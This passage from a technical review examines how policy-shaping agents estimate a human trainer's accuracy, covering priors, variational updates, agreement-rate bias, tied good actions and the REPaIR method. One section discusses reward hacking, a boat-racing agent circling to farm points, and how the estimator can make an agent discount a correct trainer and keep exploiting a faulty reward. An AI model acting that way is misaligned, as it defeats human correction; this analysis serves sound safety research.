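### How much does the prior matter?

Without a prior, an agent that starts with an accuracy estimate of 0.5 ignores its trainer until experience changes that estimate, so it wastes the labels when they would be most useful. A prior with a mean of 0.9 gives the labels a large weight from the first game. The prior can also differ from trainer to trainer. If a designer has tested someone on 20 states with obvious answers and 16 labels were correct, adding those counts to a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives Beta(17, 5).

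Erskine and colleagues used Beta(90, 10) for every trainer. This prior puts C between about 0.83 and 0.95 with 95% probability. It gives an inverted trainer a probability of about three in a billion billion, yet one of the four simulated trainers in their grid games had a C of 0.3.

The agent reads an inverted trainer's labels the wrong way round for as long as the mean of its distribution stays above 0.5. If it could see which labels were correct, the mean would reach 0.5 after (α−β)/(1−2C) labels on average:

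| Prior | Mean | Labels needed, C = 0.4 | Labels needed, C = 0.3 | Labels needed, C = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 400 | 200 | 133 |

With a Beta(90, 10) prior, a trainer who is right 30% of the time has to give more than 200 labels before the agent starts treating each label as evidence for its opposite. The trainer with C = 0.4 takes the longest to detect but also does the least damage per label.

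In practice the agent has to use its experience to infer whether a label is correct, and the wait is longer when that experience is weak. Suppose every label falls in a different two-action state, and the agent's experience favours the better action in a known share of states. For a trainer with C = 0.3, the update equations then require about 210 labels if that share is 99%, 310 if it is 90% and 1,250 if it is 70%. At 50%, no number of labels is enough, because the agent starts by assuming that the labels are mostly correct and nothing it has learned from reward contradicts them.

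Whether this matters depends on how quickly labels arrive. In the blood glucose experiment described below, each trainer labelled about a tenth of the agent's moves, and an episode could last 480 moves. At up to 48 labels per episode, a trainer could give 200 labels in about five of the 2,000 episodes. In a task where people give only a few hundred labels, the same prior could keep the agent's estimate of trainer accuracy on the wrong side of 0.5 throughout. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, in Bayesian methods of this kind, updating alone doesn't guarantee that a wrong prior stops mattering soon enough.

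A group of trainers offers some protection. When the four trainers in the grid games, with C at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, all label the same action, 2.6 of the four labels are correct on average, so an agent that at first trusts them equally is still guided correctly more often than not. An agent whose only trainer is inverted lacks this protection.

Crowdsourcing researchers have tried much weaker priors. In *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Peng and Ihler (2012) derived essentially the same updates for workers who answer yes-or-no questions, and found that the results depended critically on the prior. They recommend Beta(2, 1), which worked well in their simulations even when the workers' accuracies were drawn from a very different distribution. They also point out that fixing the accuracy amounts to using an infinitely strong prior. With Beta(90, 10), the agent behaves much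 as if Ĉ were fixed at 0.9 until the trainer has given around 100 labels.

At the other extreme, a symmetric prior such as Beta(1, 1) treats C and 1−C as equally likely. Liu and colleagues often got worse results with such a prior when labels were few, because nothing else in their data could distinguish C from 1−C. An Advise agent can use its experience to distinguish them, so a symmetric prior is a viable option. But the step is then ψ(1) − ψ(1) = 0 at the start, and the labels have no effect until experience favours some actions over others.

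### Does uncertainty make the agent more cautious?

The example of two "right" labels is simple enough to solve exactly. Under a prior of Beta(9, 1), the first label is correct with probability 9/10. If it was correct, the distribution becomes Beta(10, 1) and the second label is correct with probability 10/11. If a is really the worse action, both labels are mistakes. The probability of the first mistake is 1/10, but the probability of the second is 2/11, because a trainer who has made one mistake is more likely to make another. The odds that a is the better action are therefore

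(9/10 × 10/11) / (1/10 × 2/11) = 45

An agent that used the mean as its Ĉ would multiply the odds by 9 for each label and get 81. Exact averaging over C makes the agent more cautious, which is desirable because the labels all come from the same trainer, and if that trainer is worse than expected, every label is less reliable.

The variational update loses this connection because it treats C as independent of which action is best. It uses the average log-odds step. The log-odds grow without limit as C approaches 1, so the possibility of an almost perfect trainer raises this average a lot. For Beta(9, 1), the average step is 2.72, compared with 2.20 at the mean of C, so each label multiplies the odds by about 15. Two labels give odds of 229 if the agent keeps its prior distribution for C, and 343 if it runs the alternating updates until they converge.

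These figures are calculations from Erskine and colleagues' equations, not results they report. The table repeats them for heavier distributions with the same mean.

| Distribution for C | Exact averaging | Mean used as Ĉ | Variational, prior unchanged | Variational, after all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 45 | 81 | 229 | 343 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 74 | 81 | 89 | 92 |
| Beta(900, 100) | 80 | 81 | 82 | 82 |

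In every row, exact averaging gives less trust than using the mean alone, and the variational method gives more. The gap between the exact and variational results is widest when the agent knows least about its trainer, which is when Erskine and colleagues expect the distribution to be most useful. The gap also grows with each additional agreeing label. With a Beta(9, 1) prior and five "right" labels, the exact odds are about 1,300, while the variational step at the prior gives about 800,000.

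The agent uses these beliefs as its policy, so the difference affects what it does. After two labels, it would try the other action once in 46 visits with exact averaging, but only once in 344 with the variational method. If both labels were wrong, an agent using the variational method would take much longer to find out from reward.

With the prior that Erskine and colleagues chose, the error is small (odds of 92 instead of 74). But a designer who worries about inverted trainers has good reason to choose a lighter prior, and the approximation overstates the odds more as the prior gets lighter. Beta(9, 1) shortens the wait for a trainer with C = 0.3 from 200 labels to 20, but the odds after two labels are more than seven times too high.

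The distribution for C can also become too narrow. Suppose the agent has one label in each of 900 two-action states, and its own experience favors neither action in any of them. These labels contain no information about C, since a good trainer and an inverted one would produce them with equal probability, so the exact distribution would stay at Beta(90, 10), with a standard deviation of 0.030. The variational method still adds 900 expected labels to the counts. The mean hardly moves, but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.009. This would mislead anyone who used the distribution to manage the trainers. Yamagata and colleagues suggest using their own estimates for this purpose. A low value could prompt the manager to instruct or replace a trainer, or to check whether the reward function is wrong.

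There is some evidence that the approximation does little harm. On simulated workers, Liu and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that uses the mean of the Beta distribution in place of the digamma terms, and with belief propagation, which averages over each worker's accuracy exactly and approximates only the links between questions. All three had similar error rates. However, an error rate depends only on which answer is judged more probable. Doubling the log-odds of every answer would leave it unchanged, but would make an Advise agent explore less and rely less on its own experience.

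In Griffith and colleagues' 2013 test, an agent that overestimated its trainer's accuracy learned faster than one that used the true value. If the variational method speeds up learning when labels are plentiful, some of the gain may come from the same overconfidence rather than from handling uncertainty better.

Belief propagation would be a natural alternative for Advise, though nobody seems to have tried it with policy shaping. It gives the exact answer of 45 on the example above, and Liu and colleagues found a way to run it in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of labels per worker.

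The simpler version, which uses the mean of the distribution, may be enough. With a Beta(2, 1) prior and one label that the agent is sure was correct, the standard point estimate is the peak of the updated distribution, at C = 1, where EM can get stuck. The mean is 0.75, so later labels can still change it. Using the mean therefore gives most of the protection against extreme values without the digamma function, and it is closer to the exact odds than the variational method in every row of the table above.

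A distribution over C also can't help if one number can't describe the trainer's accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested their methods on a dataset in which 39 people judged whether 108 photographs showed one of two similar birds. Every method did poorly with a single accuracy per person and much better with separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" answers. The change made no difference on two language datasets. Advise would have the same problem with a trainer who says "right" too readily, and a distribution over C couldn't represent that bias.

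### What the 2025 experiments tested

Erskine and colleagues tested the estimator separately in only one experiment, the Pac-Man comparison with true values of C from 0.8 to 0.2. Each result is an average over 50 trials of 1,000 games, and the agents did not choose which moves the trainer labelled.

An agent with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 learned poorly whenever the true C differed, while the agent that estimated C coped even with the two inverted trainers. If this test used Beta(90, 10), as the settings for the grid games suggest, the agent must have collected enough labels and experience to overcome a prior that almost ruled out those trainers.

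When the true C was 0.8, the fixed value did better than the estimate. The prior starts too high for this trainer, which may explain part of the difference. Even if the estimator could observe whether each label was correct, its mean would fall only to 0.85 after 100 labels and 0.82 after 400. Erskine and colleagues didn't run the equivalent comparison for the other three trainers, so the performance lost by estimating C is known for only one true value.

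This is good evidence that estimating C is better than assuming a wrong value, which Yamagata and colleagues had already found with their point estimator. It doesn't show whether keeping a distribution helps, because the experiment had no agent with the same prior and the same pooling but a single number for C. The experiment also didn't vary the number of labels, so the expected advantage with sparse feedback remains untested.

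The other experiments compare ways of choosing which moves to label. In each, one agent learns without a trainer, another gets labels on randomly chosen moves, and a third asks about the moves where it is least certain which action is best. Both agents with labels use the same estimator, so the difference between them reflects only how the moves were chosen. The difference between either of them and the agent without a trainer reflects the combined value of the labels and of estimating their reliability.

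In the blood glucose experiment, the agent chose insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes, and its score was the share of time during training that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For the simulated adult, the score was 60.6% without labels, 80.4% with labels on random moves and 88.6% when the agent chose which moves to ask about. The order was the same for the child and the adolescent. In Pac-Man, the area under the learning curve was 547, 632 and 661 for the same three agents. On the hardest of four maps in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, it was 0, 19 and 26. In a taxi game and on the easiest Frozen Lake maps, the scores of the two agents that received labels were much closer. These results support asking about uncertain moves in at least some tasks. But an agent that fixed every trainer's C at a value such as 0.8 might have done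 almost as well, since four of the five trainers in the glucose task were right at least 60% of the time.

The agent doesn't use its uncertainty about the trainers to choose its questions. The formula that ranks the moves contains a single value of C, and all the trainers then label the moves at the top of the list. It does account for uncertainty about the Q-values, by modelling each as a normal distribution that narrows as the agent tries the action more often. The variational update could use these distributions to estimate P, the probability that each action is best, but it uses Boltzmann probabilities instead, which depend on the temperature as well as on the evidence.

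### Point values and choosing whom to ask

No 2026 follow-up appears to isolate the variational estimator, and some closely related work still uses single numbers. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train robots in simulation from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Their method learns one trust value per person, which multiplies the difference in estimated reward between the two trajectories. The system follows a person's choices when this value is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Trust therefore plays the same role as the log-odds step in Advise.

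When most people were reliable, the method correctly identified whose feedback to follow and whose to reverse in about 99% of synthetic tests. It also outperformed three existing methods on four control tasks. A single signed number per person was therefore enough to use feedback from inverted trainers, without tracking the number's uncertainty. But the system has no reward from the environment to check people against, so reversing the signs of both the reward and everyone's trust values fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues need a reliable majority to rule out the reversed solution.

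A distribution could be more valuable when the agent has to decide whom to ask. Two trainers may both have an estimated C of 0.7, one after 500 labels and the other after 5. Asking the second trainer can reveal whether they are much better or worse than the estimate, and the agent can benefit from knowing this in every later state. Freedman et al. (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study this kind of choice in paper recommendation and COVID-19 vaccine testing, and their algorithms beat simpler ones by choosing both when to ask and which teacher to ask. An Advise agent that did the same would need a distribution with a reliable width, but the variational method makes it too narrow whenever the agent's experience doesn't yet show which labels are correct.

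## Can the agent's own mistakes corrupt the estimate?

Every estimator described so far judges the trainer by a policy that the agent is still learning. If the agent wrongly favours an action, a correct label against that action counts as the trainer's mistake. Such errors usually fade as the agent learns, and in the Pac-Man tests the estimates ended close to the true values. The errors persist if the agent's experience stays misleading, for example because the reward function is wrong.

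### The agreement rate

With one label per state-action pair, the point estimator that Yamagata and colleagues use amounts to counting how often labels agree with the agent's experience. Suppose every state has two actions, one of which is best, and let q be the chance that the agent's experience favours the right one. The label and the experience agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the average estimate tends to

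Cq + (1−C)(1−q)

| q | Estimate if C = 0.8 | Estimate if C = 0.6 | Estimate if C = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The estimated accuracy minus 0.5 equals (2q − 1)(C − 0.5), where C is the trainer's true accuracy. At q = 0.75, the estimate includes only half of the trainer's advantage over guessing, and for C = 0.8 the agent gives each label about 45% of the weight it should have. At q = 0.5, the agent ignores the labels. At q = 0.25, it treats a good trainer as inverted and reverses the labels that could have corrected its mistakes. It also treats an inverted trainer as fairly reliable.

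An agent that knows nothing about a two-action state has a q of 0.5, so only misleading experience can push q lower. Cederborg and colleagues saw this happen in Pac-Man. Some agents learned to take the pellet in the centre of the board before the other one, which earned points immediately but sometimes let the ghost trap them. Learning sometimes didn't converge until about game 750 of 1,000. An estimator running in those games could have underestimated the accuracy of a trainer who kept labelling that move "wrong".

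The formula changes if the trainer and the agent tend to make mistakes in the same states, for example if both wrongly favour the centre pellet. If C = 0.8 and q = 0.75 as before, but the trainer errs only in states where the agent also errs, both are right in 75% of states and both are wrong in 20%. They therefore agree 95% of the time, and the estimate is too high instead of too low.

### Correcting for the agent's errors

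If q is known and the errors are independent, the agent can recover C from the agreement rate A:

C = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With A = 0.65 and q = 0.75, this gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. But q is the share of states in which the agent's experience points to the right action, so the agent can't measure it without already knowing the right actions. The value of q also varies between states and changes as the agent learns.

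A moderate error in q can badly distort the estimate of C. If the true q is 0.75 but the agent assumes 0.65, the formula returns a C of 1, which would mean the labels are never wrong. If it assumes 0.9, the formula returns 0.69. The correction also multiplies the random error in A by 1/(2q−1), which is 10 when q = 0.55. With 100 labels, a standard error of about 0.05 in A would then become about 0.5 in the corrected C, making the estimate useless.

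Estimators that pool all pairs before computing C, including the variational one, make this correction implicitly. They use the agent's confidence in place of q, so they remove the bias only if that confidence is accurate. If the agent is almost certain about every action but right in only 75% of states, the pooled estimate is 0.65, the same as the simple average.

### Boltzmann probabilities measure the wrong thing

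Yamagata and colleagues represent the agent's confidence by treating the Boltzmann probability of *choosing* each action as the probability that it is *best*. At their temperature of 1.5, a Q-value gap of 10 points gives odds of about 786 to 1, whether the agent has tried the two actions once or a thousand times.

One game can produce a much larger gap. Winning earns 500 points, which at the learning rate of 0.05 raises the winning move's Q-value from zero to about 25. An untried alternative still has a value of zero, so the odds in favour of the winning move are about 17 million to 1. A losing move has the same odds against it, even if it lost only because the ghost happened to turn the wrong way at a junction. The estimator then treats any label that contradicts these odds as the trainer's error.

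*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticises this use of exponentiated values more generally, showing that the resulting "posterior" need not be close to the agent's real probability that an action is optimal. In the paper's example, one action pays 1 point, another pays either +2 or −2 with equal probability in the agent's prior, and all the others pay slightly less than 1. The uncertain action is best with probability 0.5, but its expected reward is zero, so with ten actions and a temperature of 1.5 the Boltzmann formula gives it a probability of only about 5%. If a reliable trainer labelled that action "right", the point estimator would count the label as a mistake.

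The formula can also make the agent too unsure. If an action is better by one point, its Boltzmann probability is 66% even after the agent has learned both values perfectly. This does little harm to an estimator that only counts agreements, since the agent still favours the right action. A pooled estimator, however, predicts that even a perfect trainer will agree with experience only 66% of the time, so if a trainer with C = 0.8 agrees 80% of the time, the best-fitting value is 1. The temperature, which a designer chooses to control exploration, therefore also affects how reliable the trainer appears.

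*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) defines a real probability of optimality as the posterior probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. Erskine and colleagues compute a simpler approximation when their agent decides which moves to ask about. They model each Q-value as a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits. The table uses assumed values of 50 for this constant and 10 for the Q-value gap.

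| Visits to each action | Probability from visit counts | Boltzmann probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.999 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Using the middle column to judge the trainer would prevent one lucky game from determining the estimate, but the confidence could still be inaccurate. The designer has to choose the base number by hand, and the Q-values start far from their true values. At a learning rate of 0.05, a Q-value that should reach 100 has moved only 40% of the way there after ten visits.

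### The labels influence the evidence against which they are judged

Labels affect which actions the agent takes, and therefore which rewards it sees, so labels and experience are less independent than the product rule assumes.

This influence isn't necessarily harmful. If an agent kept an accurate distribution over each Q-value, as Griffith and colleagues try to do with Bayesian Q-learning, the distribution would reflect how little the agent had learned about an action that the labels steered it away from. The Boltzmann formula loses that information, so it can't distinguish an action worth zero from one the agent has never tried.

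Suppose action a is worth 100 points and action b is worth 120, and a false label leads the agent to take a on its first 20 visits. At a learning rate of 0.05, a's Q-value reaches about 64 while b's stays at zero. The agent is now practically certain that a is better, so it counts the false label as correct. Following the label has therefore raised the agent's estimate of the trainer's accuracy. If the actions were worth −100 and −80 instead, a's Q-value would fall to about −64, the untried b would look better, and the agent would soon discover the mistake.

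Such self-confirmation is one possible reason why the estimates rose in the wearable-sensor experiment by Yamagata and colleagues. The results don't exclude it, but this explanation is less likely than it would be in a game with positive rewards, because the reward consisted only of penalties. If the Q-values started at zero, as the estimator's weighting formula requires, following the advice would have made the recommended option look worse than an untried one.

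Labels can also reduce the agent's trust in a good trainer when they steer the agent towards the best action. In the earlier four-action example, experience did not favour any action, and a trainer with C = 0.8 got an average estimate of 0.65 when the agent took all four equally often. With Q-values that are equal but not zero, the average drops to 0.5 if the labels lead the agent to take the best action half the time, because the labels on that action give the low estimates. As the estimate falls, the labels influence the agent less, so the estimate would probably hover a little above 0.5 until the Q-values separated.

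### Counting experience twice

The point estimator uses the experience policy to set Ĉ, and the agent then multiplies the labels by the same policy to choose its action. If Ĉ comes mainly from the state where the agent is choosing, the agent's experience there counts twice.

Suppose a state has two actions, a and b. The agent's experience favours b by 0.7 to 0.3, but the trainer has labelled a "right" four times and "wrong" once. The estimate of C from this pair of actions is 0.204, because the labels contradict the agent's experience. If the agent used that value as its Ĉ, it would read the labels in reverse and put the probability of a at 0.7%. But if every value of C was equally likely beforehand, the exact answer is still 30%, because labels from one state can't distinguish a good trainer from an inverted one. Using the point estimate raises the probability of b from 70% to 99.3% because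 it mistakenly counts the agent's own preference as independent evidence.

In practice Ĉ averages over many pairs, so one state usually has little influence on it. The problem is greatest at the start, when the first pair with any weight can determine Ĉ completely, and in tasks where the trainer has labelled only a few states. A program could avoid most of the problem by leaving out a state's own labels when computing the Ĉ used in that state. None of the versions published by Yamagata, Erskine and their colleagues does this.

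The variational version includes the experience policy only once, as a prior, and updates C and the action probabilities together. This structure is sounder, but it still relies on Boltzmann probabilities and on an approximation that can make the agent overconfident.

### Does the adaptive learning rate help?

States where the agent has learned nothing do not influence Ĉ, because of the weighting by Q-values and label counts. In Pac-Man, the largest Q-values probably occur near the end of a game, when a win or a loss is a move or two away and the right choice is often obvious. The weighting should therefore favour states with a high q.

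The weighting doesn't distinguish well-learned values from lucky ones. A single win gives a state a total of 25 and makes the agent almost certain there, so the state gets weight before its Q-values are reliable.

The formula for the learning rate also assumes that the error in the current Ĉ is independent of the error in the next pair's estimate. If an agent overrates the centre pellet, it makes the same mistake in many neighbouring states, and the errors all push Ĉ in the same direction. Averaging reduces random scatter but doesn't remove a shared bias. At q = 0.75 and C = 0.8, a thousand pairs would give an estimate very close to 0.65, and the algorithm's measure of its own precision would wrongly indicate that this estimate was accurate.

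The decay factor in the 2021 version gives better protection. The algorithm also recomputes a pair's estimate from the agent's current experience on every visit. When the agent's assessment of an action reverses, the pair's estimate reverses at once and Ĉ soon follows, so a temporary mistake doesn't affect Ĉ permanently.

However, the agent can take longer to change its mind if it is reading a good trainer's labels in reverse. Suppose the better of two actions has three net "right" labels. With Ĉ = 0.35, an agent guided by the labels alone would take that action about once in seven visits, which is often enough to learn its value. With Ĉ = 0.2, it would take the action only once in 65 visits. The agent usually recovers eventually because the rewards favour the better action whenever the agent tries it.

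### When people approve of more than one good move

The trainer and the agent can disagree without either being wrong, because a state may have several good actions and the two may prefer different ones. The 2015 experiment by Cederborg and colleagues shows how much this can matter.

The researchers recruited 26 volunteers from their university community, let them play Pac-Man for five minutes, and then showed them videos of games on two boards. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and gave no feedback about 30% of the time. For comparison, a simulated trainer that had learned one policy that always won labelled the same moves. It labelled a move "right" if it matched that policy and "wrong" otherwise, but gave no label if the situation had never come up in its training.

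Cederborg and colleagues then trained agents for 1,000 games with each set of labels, always with Ĉ at 0.7. People were more useful than the simulated trainer, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
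| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

With open instructions, people's labels improved the score twice as much as the simulated trainer's on one board and more than three times as much on the other. Cederborg and colleagues examined the labels and found that the simulated trainer had rejected moves that led to a win by a different route, though it was reliable where only one move would escape the ghost. People could approve of several good strategies, which suits the study's per-action formula. The reported confidence intervals are narrow, but they understate the uncertainty about how other people would do, because they are calculated as if 30 training runs from the same person's labels were independent samples.

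The instructions also changed what a label meant. People who were told that silence meant "good" were asked to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. This is close to the definition of a label in Advise, yet it produced less useful data than the open instructions. People who were told that silence meant "bad" were asked to approve of reasonably good moves and reject only serious mistakes, and their labels were almost as useful as those given under open instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the special instructions always came second and each group had only 13 people. It still suggests that a strict trainer can be less helpful than a lenient one, and that C depends on what people think they are being asked to judge.

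The study didn't estimate anyone's C. If it had, the lenient trainers might have received low estimates. Suppose three of the four actions in a state are equally good, and the agent has learned their values exactly. The Boltzmann formula gives each a one-third probability of being the best, so each counts as probably not the best. If a flawless trainer labels all three "right", the 2019 version of the estimator gives that trainer an estimate of zero. The 2021 version gives one third if the three actions have equally many labels. With two equally good actions, both versions stay at 0.5. The estimate gets worse as the agent improves, because the agent stops taking the bad moves on which it and the trainer agree.

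The variational version has a milder form of the problem because its prior initially favors high trainer accuracy. If "right" labels fall evenly on three tied actions, each label adds one third to the correct count and two thirds to the incorrect count. Starting from Beta(90, 10), about 240 such labels would lower the mean to 0.5.

An agent that chooses its own questions may reach these states especially often. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in games with many good solutions, an agent can be uncertain between several acceptable moves even though none is clearly better. Their measure of uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, and when three of four actions tie for best, it gives each of the three 0.97. The agent would therefore ask many of its questions in states where the trainer's approval tells it little and also lowers its estimate of the trainer's accuracy.

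The repeated misjudgements that Cederborg and colleagues warn about also make the estimate less reliable, because an estimator that weights pairs by their number of labels gives five copies of one mistake five times the influence. If 100 labels repeat only 20 separate judgements, the standard error of a trainer's estimated C is about 0.09 instead of 0.04, even when the agent has all the right answers.

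### When the trainer is right and the reward is wrong

The estimator assumes that an agent with enough experience will find the right action. But experience teaches the agent what earns reward, which may not be what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to get a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though it lost every race.

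Suppose a trainer labels that boat's moves by whether they help to win the race, with an accuracy of 80%. The trainer will label about four out of five circling moves "wrong". The agent has learned that circling earns reward, so it counts those labels as errors. Ĉ is an average over the moves the agent makes, and the agent spends nearly all its time circling in the lagoon, so Ĉ falls towards 0.2. The agent then treats the trainer as inverted and takes every "wrong" label as evidence that it should keep circling.

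An agent with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 could stop circling. If circling is worth 100 points more than heading for the finish, the Boltzmann log-odds in its favour are about 67 at a temperature of 1.5 and never grow beyond that. Each net "wrong" label subtracts 1.39, so 49 of them outweigh the reward. A trainer with 80% accuracy needs to give about 80 labels on the same move to reach a net 49. Estimating C protects the agent from bad trainers, but in this case it also prevents the trainer from correcting a bad reward.

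The estimator has not made an error by its own definition, because the algorithm defines the optimal action as the one that earns the most reward, and the trainer does disagree with that action. More experience makes the disagreement clearer, so the estimate doesn't recover as it does when the agent is just a beginner. If the reward favours the wrong action in a quarter of the two-action states, a fully trained agent has q = 0.75 with respect to what the designers want, and Ĉ stays at 0.65 for a trainer with C = 0.8.

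Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can solve this problem from rewards alone without some assumption about how those rewards might be corrupted. For any true reward and any way of corrupting it, they construct the opposite reward and a matching corruption that produce the same observations. A policy that does well in one case does badly in the other, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The ambiguity resembles the one between a good trainer and an inverted one.

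Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough either. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, at most two states have false rewards, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. A Bayesian agent that accounts for possible corruption can still settle permanently in a bad state. With 100 states under suspicion, it can lose 99% of the reward available at each step. It learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence that a high reward is false.

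Their solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. If at most k states are corrupt, the agent can find the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward from either one state known to be safe or more than 2k different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. They conclude that agents with several sources of evidence are likely to be the safest, and mention human evaluation as one source.

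A trainer's labels could serve this purpose because they don't pass through the game's scoring system. But estimating C, the trainer's accuracy, from the score loses much of that advantage. A designer could keep the two sources separate by measuring C beforehand in states where the reward is known to be sound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work, because it concerns rewards for states, and labels are noisy judgements of actions.

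Robots that learn from people's instructions have a similar weakness. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that infer a person's preferences from orders and may disobey an order that looks like a mistake. A robot whose model omitted something the person cared about disobeyed too often, because it mistook sensible orders for errors. The paper proposes an early test for such omissions: a robot using one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always obey its first order, so if it doesn't, its model is probably missing something. An Advise agent has no equivalent early test, because it must learn from reward before its experience can contradict the trainer's feedback.

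### What a low estimate should lead people to do

Yamagata and colleagues recognise that a low estimate can come from either the trainer or the agent's set-up, and suggest that the people managing the system find out which. If the cause is the trainer, the managers could instruct or replace that person. If it is the set-up, they should review the reward function and the way the program represents states and actions until the agent's behaviour matches the trainers' labels.

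This is sensible advice, but Ĉ alone doesn't show which cause applies. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same limit in a method that lowers a robot's confidence when the robot can't explain what a person does. The method can't tell whether the robot has the wrong model of the task or of how people behave, and it can mistake a poor model of the task for slight noise in the person's behaviour. In policy shaping, a reward that is wrong in 5% of two-action states would lower the estimate for a trainer with C = 0.8 only to 0.77, a drop too small to notice.

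How the estimate changes over time and the kind of disagreement should narrow down the cause. The patterns below follow from the calculations above, but no published experiment seems to have tested them.

| Cause | Ĉ as the agent learns | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced agent | Rises | Labels in states the agent has barely explored |
| Inverted trainer | Falls towards the true C | Labels of both kinds, from this trainer only |
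| Several good actions | Falls to 0.5 or below in the affected states | "Right" labels on moves that the agent rates no higher than others |
| Wrong reward | Falls and stays low | "Wrong" labels on the agent's favourite moves, from most trainers |

The comparison is much more useful with several trainers, because a faulty reward should lower all the good trainers' estimates together. A mistaken belief about the game shared by the trainers would do the same, so someone still has to check the disputed moves. The published experiments don't show how to distinguish the two cases. Yamagata and colleagues' simulated Pac-Man trainers learned from the same reward as the agent, as did those of Erskine and colleagues, so a trainer could never be right where the reward was wrong.

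## Can the agent do without an accurate value?

Several methods keep a fixed Ĉ, or drop the parameter, and limit the damage from bad labels by other means. They may correct suspicious labels before the feedback policy uses them, cap the trainer's influence, or tie that influence to how often the trainer and agent agree. When the trainer is a language model, designers often use the model's own confidence instead. All of these methods need information that a designer without an accurate C may also lack.

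### Checking each label against the score

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) observe in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* that trainers often go wrong in particular situations. For example, a camera loses sight of a cup whenever the robot's arm blocks its view, and a person who doesn't know the arm's joint limits approves moves that run into them. No single Ĉ describes such a trainer, so their algorithm, REPaIR, evaluates each label separately.

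During an episode (one run of the task), the agent records each state, action and label. At the end it adds up the reward, and for every label on the list it stores the total if this is the best one so far for the same state, action and label. It then places that best total on a scale from 0 to 1:

position = (best total with this label − lowest best total on record) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

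The trust in a "right" label is this position, and the trust in a "wrong" label is one minus the position. REPaIR keeps a label if its trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower one, and ignores it in between. For policy shaping in simulation, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.35 and 0.05, which gives these rules:

| Position of the best total | "Right" label | "Wrong" label |
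|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or below | Reverse | Keep |
| Between 0.05 and 0.35 | Ignore | Keep |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Keep | Keep |
| Between 0.65 and 0.95 | Keep | Ignore |
| 0.95 or above | Keep | Reverse |

The labels that survive go into the usual per-action formula with a fixed Ĉ.

An action's best total shows whether the action can be part of a good episode, not whether it is the best action. In the simulated task, an agent places objects in two bins, losing 1 point per move and gaining 100 for stopping with the right numbers. The shortest solution scores 94. An agent that puts one object too many in a bin, takes it out and then finishes scores 92. If the lowest best total on record is −20, the superfluous move sits at 0.98 on a scale from the lowest best total (0) to the highest (1), and REPaIR reverses the trainer's label of "wrong", even though that label is correct. Later bad episodes can't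 undo this, because the record keeps only the best total. In a game with chance events, a single lucky episode could make REPaIR reverse a correct "wrong" label on a dangerous move.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues stress that REPaIR also needs a correct reward function. If the function is faulty, REPaIR can reverse the trainer's negative labels on moves that exploit it.

### REPaIR against fixed values of Ĉ

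The simulation compared REPaIR (Ĉ = 0.8) with ordinary policy shaping at ten fixed values: 0.01, 0.99, and the multiples of 0.1 between them except 0.5. The trainer labelled a randomly chosen share of states correctly and the rest incorrectly. Each condition had 30 trials of 100 episodes, and the measure was the area under the learning curve. The table shows how many of the ten fixed values REPaIR significantly outperformed, roughly matched, or significantly underperformed.

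| States labelled correctly | REPaIR better | Similar | REPaIR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR won 37 of the 60 comparisons and lost 12. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say that it matched or exceeded policy shaping in 100% of the conditions, by which they mean that it did at least as well as most of the fixed values in each condition.

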